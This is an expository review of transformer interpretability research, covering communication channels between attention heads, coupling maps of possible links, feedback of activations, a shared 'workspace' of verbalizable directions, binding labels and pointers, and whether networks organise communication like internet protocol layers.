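In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for such directions between heads that researchers already knew to work together, mostly in GPT-2 small but also in Pythia-160M. Given "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, a duplicate-token head detects the repeated name, four inhibition heads pass on which name to avoid, and a mover head copies the other name.

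The composition score wasn't reliably higher for these pairs than for randomly chosen heads. Merullo and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition to split each head's weight matrix into 64 parts. Each part reads along one direction and writes along one direction, so they could score it separately.

A small example shows why splitting helps. Suppose a writer has a weight of 5 on dimension 1 and a weight of 1 on dimension 2, while a reader has a weight of 1 on dimension 2 and a weight of 5 on dimension 3. They share dimension 2, but the score for the whole matrices is only 1/26, or about 0.04, which is roughly chance level in GPT-2 small. If we split the writer by dimension, the part that writes to dimension 2 scores 0.20 and the other part scores 0.

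The real heads behaved similarly. In each inhibition head, one part aligned with the mover head much better than the rest, and in one of these heads that part scored five standard deviations above the average. The duplicate-token head used two parts to send information to the inhibition heads. Merullo and colleagues found these narrow channels for queries and values, but not in the case they tested for keys.

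To check whether the model uses the channels, they deleted the best-aligned part of one inhibition head at a time. This usually reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7% to 14%, but it had little effect for one of the four heads. The edit also changes the input to every later component, so it doesn't isolate the link to the mover head.

In a second intervention, Merullo and colleagues replaced an inhibition head's output with a vector along the direction that its best-aligned part writes, and varied the vector's length and sign. One sign made the mover head avoid the first name in the sentence, and the other made it avoid the second, regardless of which was correct. The inserted vector came from the weights and contained no information about John or Mary, so the channel carries the position of the name to avoid rather than the name itself.

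Finally, they swapped the contents of the inhibition channels between nearly identical prompts. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the original answer, but the answer changed in only 35% of cases. The channels evidently carry most of this preference, but the rest of the model still determines the answer on many prompts.

### Pointing to an item in a list

A channel that indicates one of two names needs only one bit. To test more candidates, Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 a list of objects, then the same list shuffled with one object missing, and had it name the missing object. They used 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20.

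Varying one inhibition part could move the mover head's attention only to the first or last object in the list, but varying three together could also move it to the others. Merullo and colleagues set each of the three parts to values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, and recorded which object the mover head attended to most. The resulting three-dimensional space divided into regions, one for each position in the list. Each additional object took up a wedge of the space, and at around nine or ten objects the wedges became small and began to break up.

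A pointer that distinguishes nine positions carries about 3.2 bits. The crowding may also explain why GPT-2 does worse on longer lists. Merullo and colleagues tested this by setting the three parts to a region that matched the correct answer's position. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects and to about 51% with eight, roughly what the unaltered model achieved with four.

Because the intervention supplies the answer's position, it shows that later layers can use a good pointer, but not that the model can compute one. The gain in accuracy measures how much of the failure came from sending a poor pointer. With eight objects, the model still gets about half of the answers wrong even when the pointer is chosen to suit the right position, so these errors probably come from crowding in the channel or faults later in the model. A wider search might find better settings, since Merullo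 and colleagues left out the fourth inhibition head and tried only one range.

### A map of every possible link

Merullo and colleagues knew where to look because others had already traced the circuit. Wang instead scored every pair of components in seven models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B. The coupling coefficient is the composition score extended to any writer and reader:

C² = Σ pₖ qₗ cos²θₖₗ.

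Here qₗ is the share of the writer's squared weight on its l-th direction, pₖ is the reader's share on its k-th direction, and θₖₗ is the angle between those directions. The coefficient is large only if both components concentrate their weight on nearly the same directions. The map covers 18 classes of connection, ranging from head-to-head links through queries, keys or values to neuron-to-neuron links. It includes the matrices that bring tokens into the stream and turn the final activation into predictions. GPT-2 small has about 630 million possible links and Pythia-6.9B about 130 billion.

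Whether a score is unusual depends on the baseline, and Wang first uses randomly rotated directions. In each model, between 70% and 89% of head pairs lay more than two standard deviations from this chance level, some much better aligned and others much closer to perpendicular. In GPT-2 small, 55% of the links through keys were above chance and 34% below, compared with 25% and 65% of the links through values. At the start of training, only 2% to 3% were that far from chance in either direction. In the Pythia models with public training records, strong alignment appeared within the first thousand steps, and below-chance alignment appeared only after that.

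This comparison shows that training organises the weights, but it can't identify particular messages, because nearly half of all head-to-head links in GPT-2 small count as strong. Wang therefore also compared each link with others of the same class that span the same number of layers. A link enters the map if its score stands out from the typical score in its group, with a threshold meant to keep false discoveries below 5%. This selected 1,051 of 28,512 head-to-head links in GPT-2 small. The 5% figure depends on ordinary scores within a group following a bell curve.

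In one of the main findings, the share of pairs with a link roughly doubled with distance, and the selected links spanned a median of five layers, compared with four for all possible links. But Wang compared distant pairs only with other distant pairs, so the linked ones may stand out because the typical distant pair has a low score. In the second comparison, against random rotations, many of the strong couplings ran from heads in layers 2 to 6 to heads one to three layers later. The heads in layer 0 were an exception, aligning less than chance with those in layers 1 to 7 but strongly with those in layers 10 and 11.

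Models such as Pythia rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the distance between tokens. Merullo and colleagues thought the score could not be calculated cleanly for queries and keys in such models. Wang's formula leaves out the rotation, so its query-key scores for Pythia strictly apply only to a query and a key at the same position.

### From possible links to actual messages

Wang states that the map shows only potential connections between components. Two components can have well-aligned weights and never communicate, either because the first writes nothing along the shared direction on real text or because a third component erases the message before the second reads it. A poorly aligned pair can communicate if the first component's output is large enough for a small overlap to matter.

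Because the stream is a sum, we can test a link between two components exactly by subtracting the writer's contribution from the reader's input, leaving every other component's input unchanged, and checking whether the reader's output and the model's prediction change. Repeating this for strong and weak links would show how well the coupling coefficient predicts communication.

Wang's own interventions act on groups of heads. An algorithm divided GPT-2's head-to-head map into five communities, each spanning at least eight of the model's twelve layers. One community, with 30 heads, contained all five known induction heads and two of the three name movers. To test it, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy and measured how much lower the loss was on the copy. Freezing the 30 heads' outputs at their average values removed 94.7% of this reduction. Freezing random sets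 of heads, with the same number in each layer as the community, removed a median of 1.9%.

This is good evidence that researchers can locate much of the copying machinery from the weights alone. But freezing the five induction heads by themselves already destroyed 60.8%, so the evidence would be stronger if the control froze those five together with 25 random heads. That would show how much the map adds to what researchers already knew.

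Wang also used the map to find two directions that many components share and that carry information about position. Deleting them from the stream destroyed 82% to 96% of the copying advantage in six models, while deleting two random directions had little effect. However, the deletion damaged far more than copying in Pythia-6.9B. Its loss on ordinary text rose by 8.6 nats, which means that the correct token typically received about 5,000 times less probability. In GPT-2 small the loss rose by 1.6 nats, a factor of five, so the evidence for a specific copying channel is better there.

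### What passes from one token to the next

A language model generates text one token at a time, adding each token to the text before running again. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. The activation that produced the token may contain thousands of numbers.

Besides the token, the model stores keys and values from each layer, and later positions can attend to them. But Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that only layers above the one that produced a result can read it at later positions. In a 12-layer model, a result from layer 10 is available later only to layers 11 and 12. To process it again starting from the first layer, the model has to write it out as a token or recompute it.

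Their full-bandwidth transformer feeds the last layer's activation h back into the first layer along with the new token's embedding e. The combined input is

(W₁h) ⊙ σ(W₂e),

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, σ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The old activation supplies the content, and the token controls how much of each entry gets through.

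Feeding activations back one token at a time would make training very slow, so Wang and colleagues ran the model over each text in several passes, processing all the tokens in parallel and moving each activation one position to the right between passes. Most of the training used a single pass. When a quarter of the batches used two passes, the feedback became unstable if they repeated it more times than in training. Giving 3% of the batches a third pass kept it stable.

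They trained models with a billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens and then tuned them to follow instructions. At 400 billion tokens, with about 28% more computation in the main training run than an ordinary transformer needs, the scores in percent were:

| Test | Ordinary transformer | Feedback model, feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt processed twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
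| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 68.4 | 67.9 | 71.0 | 71.8 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 46.4 | 46.0 | 45.4 | 48.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.9 | 46.5 | 47.2 | 47.6 |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.3 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 41.7 |

The results with feedback off and on come from the same weights, so comparing them isolates the channel's effect. The difference is clear only for GSM8K. On MATH-500, feedback alone lowered the score by 0.6 points, or about three of the 500 problems. Processing the prompt twice helped on every test, but it also gives the model more computation.

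Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence of what the feedback makes available by using probes on artificial sequences. At the end of each sequence, they tried to read a state determined by its first tokens. Probes on the early layers were much more accurate with feedback, as we would expect if those layers receive results from the top of the network. Before instruction tuning, models with feedback also often reached their answers in fewer tokens, but this effect was weaker after tuning or when the prompt included solved examples.

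Feeding the top-layer activation back into the network increases "bandwidth" only in the sense of usable information. The activation is a deterministic function of the tokens so far, so feeding it back saves the next step some computation but adds no mutual information beyond what the text already provides.

In one of the paper's own measurements, three parallel passes reconstructed the stored keys and values from only the text of four model-written solutions, which averaged 420 tokens. The errors were about 1.2%, and the predicted next token was the same at 99.88% of positions. Three passes allow a result to return to the bottom of the network only twice, so longer chains of feedback added little in these solutions, even though the channel could in principle have carried a running calculation through hundreds of tokens.

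### A small shared space within the stream

Most messages in the residual stream may be read by only a few components. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) looks for messages that many components read. The idea comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain's specialised processes share a workspace of limited capacity. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

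The researchers' method, the Jacobian lens, gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. They calculated how a small change to an activation would affect the last layer at the same position and all later positions, then averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts. A token's direction is the one that most increases its score under this average effect. An activation with a large component along the direction for "orange" therefore makes the model more likely to mention oranges at some point, even if the next word is something else. The researchers call the set of activations that combine a few of these directions J-space.

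About 25 directions were typically active at once in the middle layers, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. The researchers also had the model read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words it had already read ranked among the 25 strongest directions in at least one layer, and only one or two did in any single layer. When all the words belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the entire list appeared after the first few words, including words the model had not yet read.

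The second result shows that counting words doesn't measure the amount of information, since one message, "animals", activates dozens of directions. The first result is not a capacity in Shannon's sense, because the model only had to read the lists and may have dropped earlier words because it didn't need them. A test of capacity would make the model use more and more unrelated words at once until it fails, as the laundry lists did for GPT-2.

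Interventions give more evidence about which computations read from this space. Researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the component of its activations along the "Spanish" direction with one along the "French" direction. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have relied on other information about the language that the swap didn't change.

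Character counting showed a similar split. No numbers appeared in the J-space when the model only had to break lines at the right width, and replacing the directions for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties did not affect the line breaks. When the model was asked for the count, the numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed its answer from 46 to 65. Presumably the curve that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku is used for line breaking, and other components copy the count into the J-space when a question requires it.

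Removing the ten strongest directions at each position, across many layers, barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification but reduced accuracy on problems with a hidden intermediate step to near zero. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Written tokens can apparently carry some of what the shared space otherwise would, even though each token holds at most about 16 bits.

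The weights also appear to favour these messages. Feed-forward blocks in the middle layers amplified the J-space directions about ten times as much as random ones. The method partly explains this, because a direction that strongly affects later outputs is likely to be one that later layers amplify. The evidence from attention heads is less open to this objection. The researchers switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that best copied J-space directions from one position to another. The model's rate of reporting a concept inserted into the prompt's activations then fell from 54% to 9%, while switching off equally many random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. In ordinary text, switching off the selected heads changed the next-token prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

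## Whether networks organise communication in protocol layers

Thousands of components share the residual stream, much as millions of computers share the cables of the internet. Computers can share these cables because they follow protocols, which are agreed rules for formatting and handling messages. Engineers arrange these protocols in layers. If training produced a similar arrangement in neural networks, we could study each protocol layer separately instead of tracing every message from end to end.

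### One message through the stack

Suppose a mail program on computer A sends the word "hello" to one on computer B through a router, a device that passes messages on. In the simplified stack that Graham (2023), in *Nine insights from internet engineering that help us understand brain network communication*, describes, the message starts in the application layer and goes down through a transport layer and an internet layer to a physical link. On the way down, it collects headers:

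| Where | What the message looks like |
|---|---|
| Application layer on A | hello |
| Transport layer on A | for the mail program, piece 1 / hello |
| Internet layer on A | to B / for the mail program, piece 1 / hello |
| Link from A to the router | to the router / to B / for the mail program, piece 1 / hello |
| Link from the router to B | next stop B / to B / for the mail program, piece 1 / hello |

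Each layer offers a service to the one above it. The link layer carries bits along one cable, the internet layer finds a route, and the transport layer puts the pieces in order. Each layer also hides how it works, so engineers can replace the cable with a radio link without changing the mail program. Each header is meant for the same layer on another machine. The transport layer on B reads the header written by the transport layer on A, while the router reads only as far as the address, "to B".

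Neural network layers resemble protocol layers only in name. A transformer layer adds numbers to the residual stream, where every later layer can read them, so layer 20 can read layer 3's output directly. No layer has an obvious counterpart that removes what it added. If a trained network has protocol layers, they must lie in how its components use the stream, and they needn't correspond to its numbered layers.

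### Internet engineering as a source of hypotheses about brains

Graham argues that neuroscientists usually treat the brain as a computer and ask what its signals represent. He proposes also treating it like the internet and asking how signals reach the right destination. Most of his nine principles, such as flexibility and efficiency, are too general to test directly, but three of his proposals suggest measurements.

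Comparing brains of different sizes could help show whether signals share links or have links reserved for them. On the internet, messages share links, so adding computers slows everyone down slightly. An old telephone exchange reserves a line for each call, so growth doesn't slow existing calls, although the exchange can run out of lines. If brains share links, the maximum speed of signals over paths of several steps, corrected for distance, should fall gradually from smaller to larger brains, but it shouldn't fall if they reserve them.

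Another proposed parallel concerns the timing of nerve impulses. When two messages collide at a router, both are lost, and each sender waits a random time before trying again. The longest possible wait doubles with each further collision, which produces an exponential distribution of delays. The intervals between impulses in the cortex also follow a roughly exponential distribution. But as Graham acknowledges, many processes produce this distribution. A neuron equally likely to fire at every moment would produce it without any collisions. Evidence that a neuron's intervals lengthen after competing inputs arrive together would support the parallel more strongly.

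The third proposal is about acknowledgements, the short receipts that a receiver returns when a message arrives. If no receipt comes back, the sender sends the message again. The thalamus, a relay near the centre of the brain, sends signals to the cortex and receives many more connections from it than it sends. Graham suggests that these return connections carry receipts, which stop the thalamus from resending. The scheme requires a buffer that keeps a copy of each message until its receipt arrives. Graham predicts that the thalamus has such a buffer, but these buffers remain hypothetical.

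The largest gap in the analogy is addressing, which Graham calls a major difficulty because nobody has a detailed model of how a nerve signal would carry its destination. He also points out that the internet is only one of an unknown number of good designs, and that Shannon's theory deals with one sender and one receiver rather than a network of shared links.

Artificial networks are much easier to test, because researchers can read and replace any activation. A protocol would make four predictions:

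| Signature | Intervention | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses separate from content | Exchange two addresses and leave the content alone | The network retrieves the other item |
| Interchangeable content | Replace the content under one address | The network retrieves the new content and treats other items as before |
| Stable interfaces | Replace everything on one side of a boundary | The other side works without changes |
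| Acknowledgement | Block a message | The network sends it again, but doesn't resend messages that arrived |

### Labels that link names to facts

Suppose a text states that Alice lives in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one. A language model that reads it has to record which person goes with which country. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that the model gives both members of a pair a matching label, which they call a binding ID. On their account, the activation at the k-th country is a sum,

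(vector for the country) + (label for pair k),

and the activation at the k-th name has the same form. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose label matches his.

They estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over 500 samples, so that the particular countries cancelled out. Adding this difference at the first country and subtracting it at the second exchanges the labels without exchanging the countries. In LLaMA-30B, this reversed the answers:

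| Labels exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Between the names | 0% | 1% |
| Between both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing, because when both changes were made, the labels matched again and the accuracy returned. If the changes had simply damaged the activations, making both should have done more harm than making one. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

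Feng and Steinhardt also replaced the activation at one country with an activation from the same place in another text. The model then gave the new country's capital for that person and the usual answer for the other person. Swapping the tokens' position information changed little, so the label is not simply a position.

A protocol also needs a standard format, and the labels are partly standard across tasks. With three pairs, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, the model reached 88% with labels estimated on the same task. It reached 80% and 71% with labels from tasks about fruits and coloured shapes, but only 47% with labels from a task whose attributes were several tokens long. On one question-answering task, the model used a different mechanism.

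Mixtures of valid labels often worked as labels themselves, so these labels don't form a code with a fixed list of permitted patterns. The model confused two labels only when they were close together, so distance protects labels from confusion as it protects codewords. But the experiments show no sign that the model corrects a damaged label to the nearest valid one.

### Following a pointer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how a model uses such labels. In one of their stories, Bob fills a container with beer, Carla fills another with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes is in hers. They propose that the model forms a pointer to the second drink, uses it to find a matching address at the word "coffee", and then copies the payload stored beside that address, which is the drink itself.

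To separate the pointer from the payload, they used a second story with the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, so that the correct answer, "tea", comes first. They then copied the activation at its last token into the original story. If the activation contains the drink, the model should answer "tea". If it contains a pointer to the first drink, the model should follow it in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories.

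In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, copying activations at layers 34 to 52 made the model answer "beer", and copying them after layer 56 made it answer "tea". The theory predicted an answer that the model would not normally give for either story, so this is much stronger evidence than decoding the drink's position with a probe would be.

The pointer to the drink comes from an earlier lookup, which matches the character and container in the question against copies stored at each drink. Prakash and colleagues replaced the original references at the character and container tokens, but this changed the answer only when they kept the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, the change reached both that lookup's pointer and its address, so the two still matched.

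In this two-step lookup, the output of the first lookup serves as the pointer for the second. This is the closest thing to layering in these results, but it doesn't put one message inside another. The experiments also used 80 stories on which the model already answered correctly, and with two characters an address needs only one bit.

Longer lists weaken the separation between address and content. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (*Mixing Mechanisms*, 2025) tested nine models on texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", with up to 20 groups. The pointer to a group's position worked well at both ends of the list, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour of Gemma 2 2B. The pointer was less precise there, and many of the errors involved neighbouring groups.

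The models made up for this with two other pointers. One uses the word in the question to find its partner, and the other points directly to the answer word. A combination of all three predicted the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. In ordinary use, the three pointers select the same item, which provides some redundancy. But two of them depend on the words themselves, whereas a router can deliver a packet without reading its contents.

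These addresses also differ from internet addresses in that they identify where to fetch a message from, as in a computer's memory, rather than where to send it. The evidence for addresses is good, but it supports the computer metaphor, which Graham wanted to supplement, at least as well as it supports his internet metaphor. To call a label a header, we would also have to show that components not involved in retrieval ignore it.

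### Deleting and swapping layers

A protocol stack depends on the order of its layers. If a computer added its internet header before its transport header, the router would find "for the mail program" where the destination should be. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) tested whether order matters in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters by deleting single layers and swapping adjacent ones. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Changing the first layer severely damaged performance, as did swapping the last two layers in the Pythia models, but the middle layers tolerated both kinds of change. Swaps did less harm than deletions.

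Such tolerance might suggest that the middle layers share a common format, but simple arithmetic can also produce it. Let one layer add a tenth of whatever it receives and let the next add 0.5. With an input of 10:

| Change | Output | Difference from normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | |
| Layers swapped | 11.55 | 0.05 |
| First layer deleted | 10.5 | −1 |
| Second layer deleted | 11 | −0.5 |

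Deleting a layer removes everything it adds, while swapping two layers changes their inputs only slightly, because each layer makes a small addition to a running sum. Any network with such layers should therefore tolerate swaps, whether or not it has interfaces.

Other results also point to the architecture. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) had already deleted layers from a transformer and found that only the first was crucial. They cite Veit and colleagues (2016), who found that image networks with residual connections survive the deletion of layers, while those without them do not.

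How similar two layers seem depends on the test. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared replacement, which copies one layer's weights over another's, with interchange, which swaps the two. Replacement asks whether one layer can do another's job, and interchange asks whether their order matters. Garcia used each test to choose three layers to remove, then measured the rise in perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between:

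| Model | Chosen by interchange | Chosen by replacement | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 10.2% | 48.1% | 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 39.1% | 40.4% |

On Qwen3-8B, the replacement test did worse than random choice. On Llama-3.1-8B, neither test did noticeably better than random choice, except at five layers, where both did. The 10.2% also comes from a version that removed layers only from one group of similar layers. Without that restriction, the interchange test gave 15.3%, close to the figure for random choice.

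In the Pythia models, the gap between the two tests grew during training, plausibly because the layers took on different jobs while their order continued to matter little. Layers of a protocol stack also do different jobs, but their order is essential.

### Stages without clear boundaries

Protocol layers might instead correspond to groups of layers. Lad and colleagues suggest four stages of inference:

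1. The earliest layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention to the previous five tokens is strongest there.
2. The next layers build features of the text, but the model's provisional prediction hardly improves.
3. From about halfway, many neurons that promote particular tokens appear, and the provisional prediction moves towards the final one.
4. In the last layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them, and the model adjusts its confidence.

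Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as fuzzy and note that several stages can operate at once. They also speculate that the second half of a model mirrors the first, taking apart what the first half built. This is the closest they come to describing a layer with a counterpart, and they leave it for future work.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used mutual information to distinguish heads that preserve information from heads that combine it. For each pair of heads, they measured how much information the two outputs at one generated token carried about the outputs at the next, and split this quantity into parts. Information that each head carries separately, and still carries at the next token, counts as preserved, while information available only from both heads together, as in the earlier example of two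 neurons and their product, counts towards combining.

In Qwen3-8B, the combining heads were mostly in the middle layers and the preserving heads in the outer ones. In Gemma 3 12B, removing combining heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing preserving heads reduced it least. However, the method measures change between tokens rather than between layers, so it doesn't follow a message through the network. It also reduces each head's output to its length, although two heads can produce outputs of the same length that carry entirely different information.

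In another experiment, which bears more directly on interfaces, they gave the model patterns such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same rule with different words. A classifier trained to recognise the rule in one vocabulary worked best on the other when it was given what the middle layers add to the residual stream. The words themselves were harder to recover from those additions. The middle layers thus seem to write the rule in a format shared across vocabularies, although later layers may still read the words from what earlier layers wrote.

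A stable interface requires a common format, but having one doesn't prove that the interface exists. Model stitching is a more direct test. It joins the early layers of one trained model to the later layers of another. If the boundary between two stages is a standard interface, models joined there should work with little or no adjustment, and better than models joined in the middle of a stage. Deleting and swapping layers within one model can't show this, because that model's layers were all trained together.

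### Why a transformer has little use for receipts

These experiments provide no evidence that networks use acknowledgements, which the architecture largely explains. While a transformer processes a text, information moves only up through the layers and forward through the tokens, so a component that receives a message can't reply to the one that sent it. The arithmetic is also reliable, so messages don't get lost. Graham makes a similar point about stand-alone computers, which generally don't need acknowledgements because the arrival of the requested data confirms the request.

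Transformers have the buffer that Graham's scheme requires, since the keys and values of earlier tokens remain available. A later component can fetch an item again without the sender resending it. Self-repair after damage is not enough to show resending, because a component can change its output in response to a changed input without any acknowledgement that a message arrived. One test for resending would be to corrupt a single lookup and check whether the model repeats it at the next token only when the first attempt failed.

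### What training rewards

Engineers keep interfaces clean because different people build the parts and replace them at different times. Training adjusts all the parts of a network together to reduce a single loss, and nobody replaces a layer along the way. If a later layer can improve its predictions by using an earlier layer's intermediate results, training will favour that. We would therefore expect the mixed pointers in long lists, because the words provide more evidence when an item's position is unclear, and training does not favour keeping the two separate.

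Some pressures do favour a standard format. Connecting 20 kinds of fact to 20 kinds of question would take 400 arrangements if every pair had its own format, but only 40 with a shared format, one for each kind of fact and each kind of question. Prakash and colleagues add that a model processes a story before the question appears, so it helps to store facts with addresses that any later question can use. This may be why there is much stronger evidence for addresses than for interfaces between stages.

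Training could also reward stable interfaces directly. Stochastic depth, which drops random layers during training, forces each layer to work with different neighbours. If this leads to standard formats, stitching should work better between models trained this way than between ordinary ones. The comparison would have to control for the size of each layer's additions to the residual stream, because smaller additions would make almost any change to the layers less harmful.
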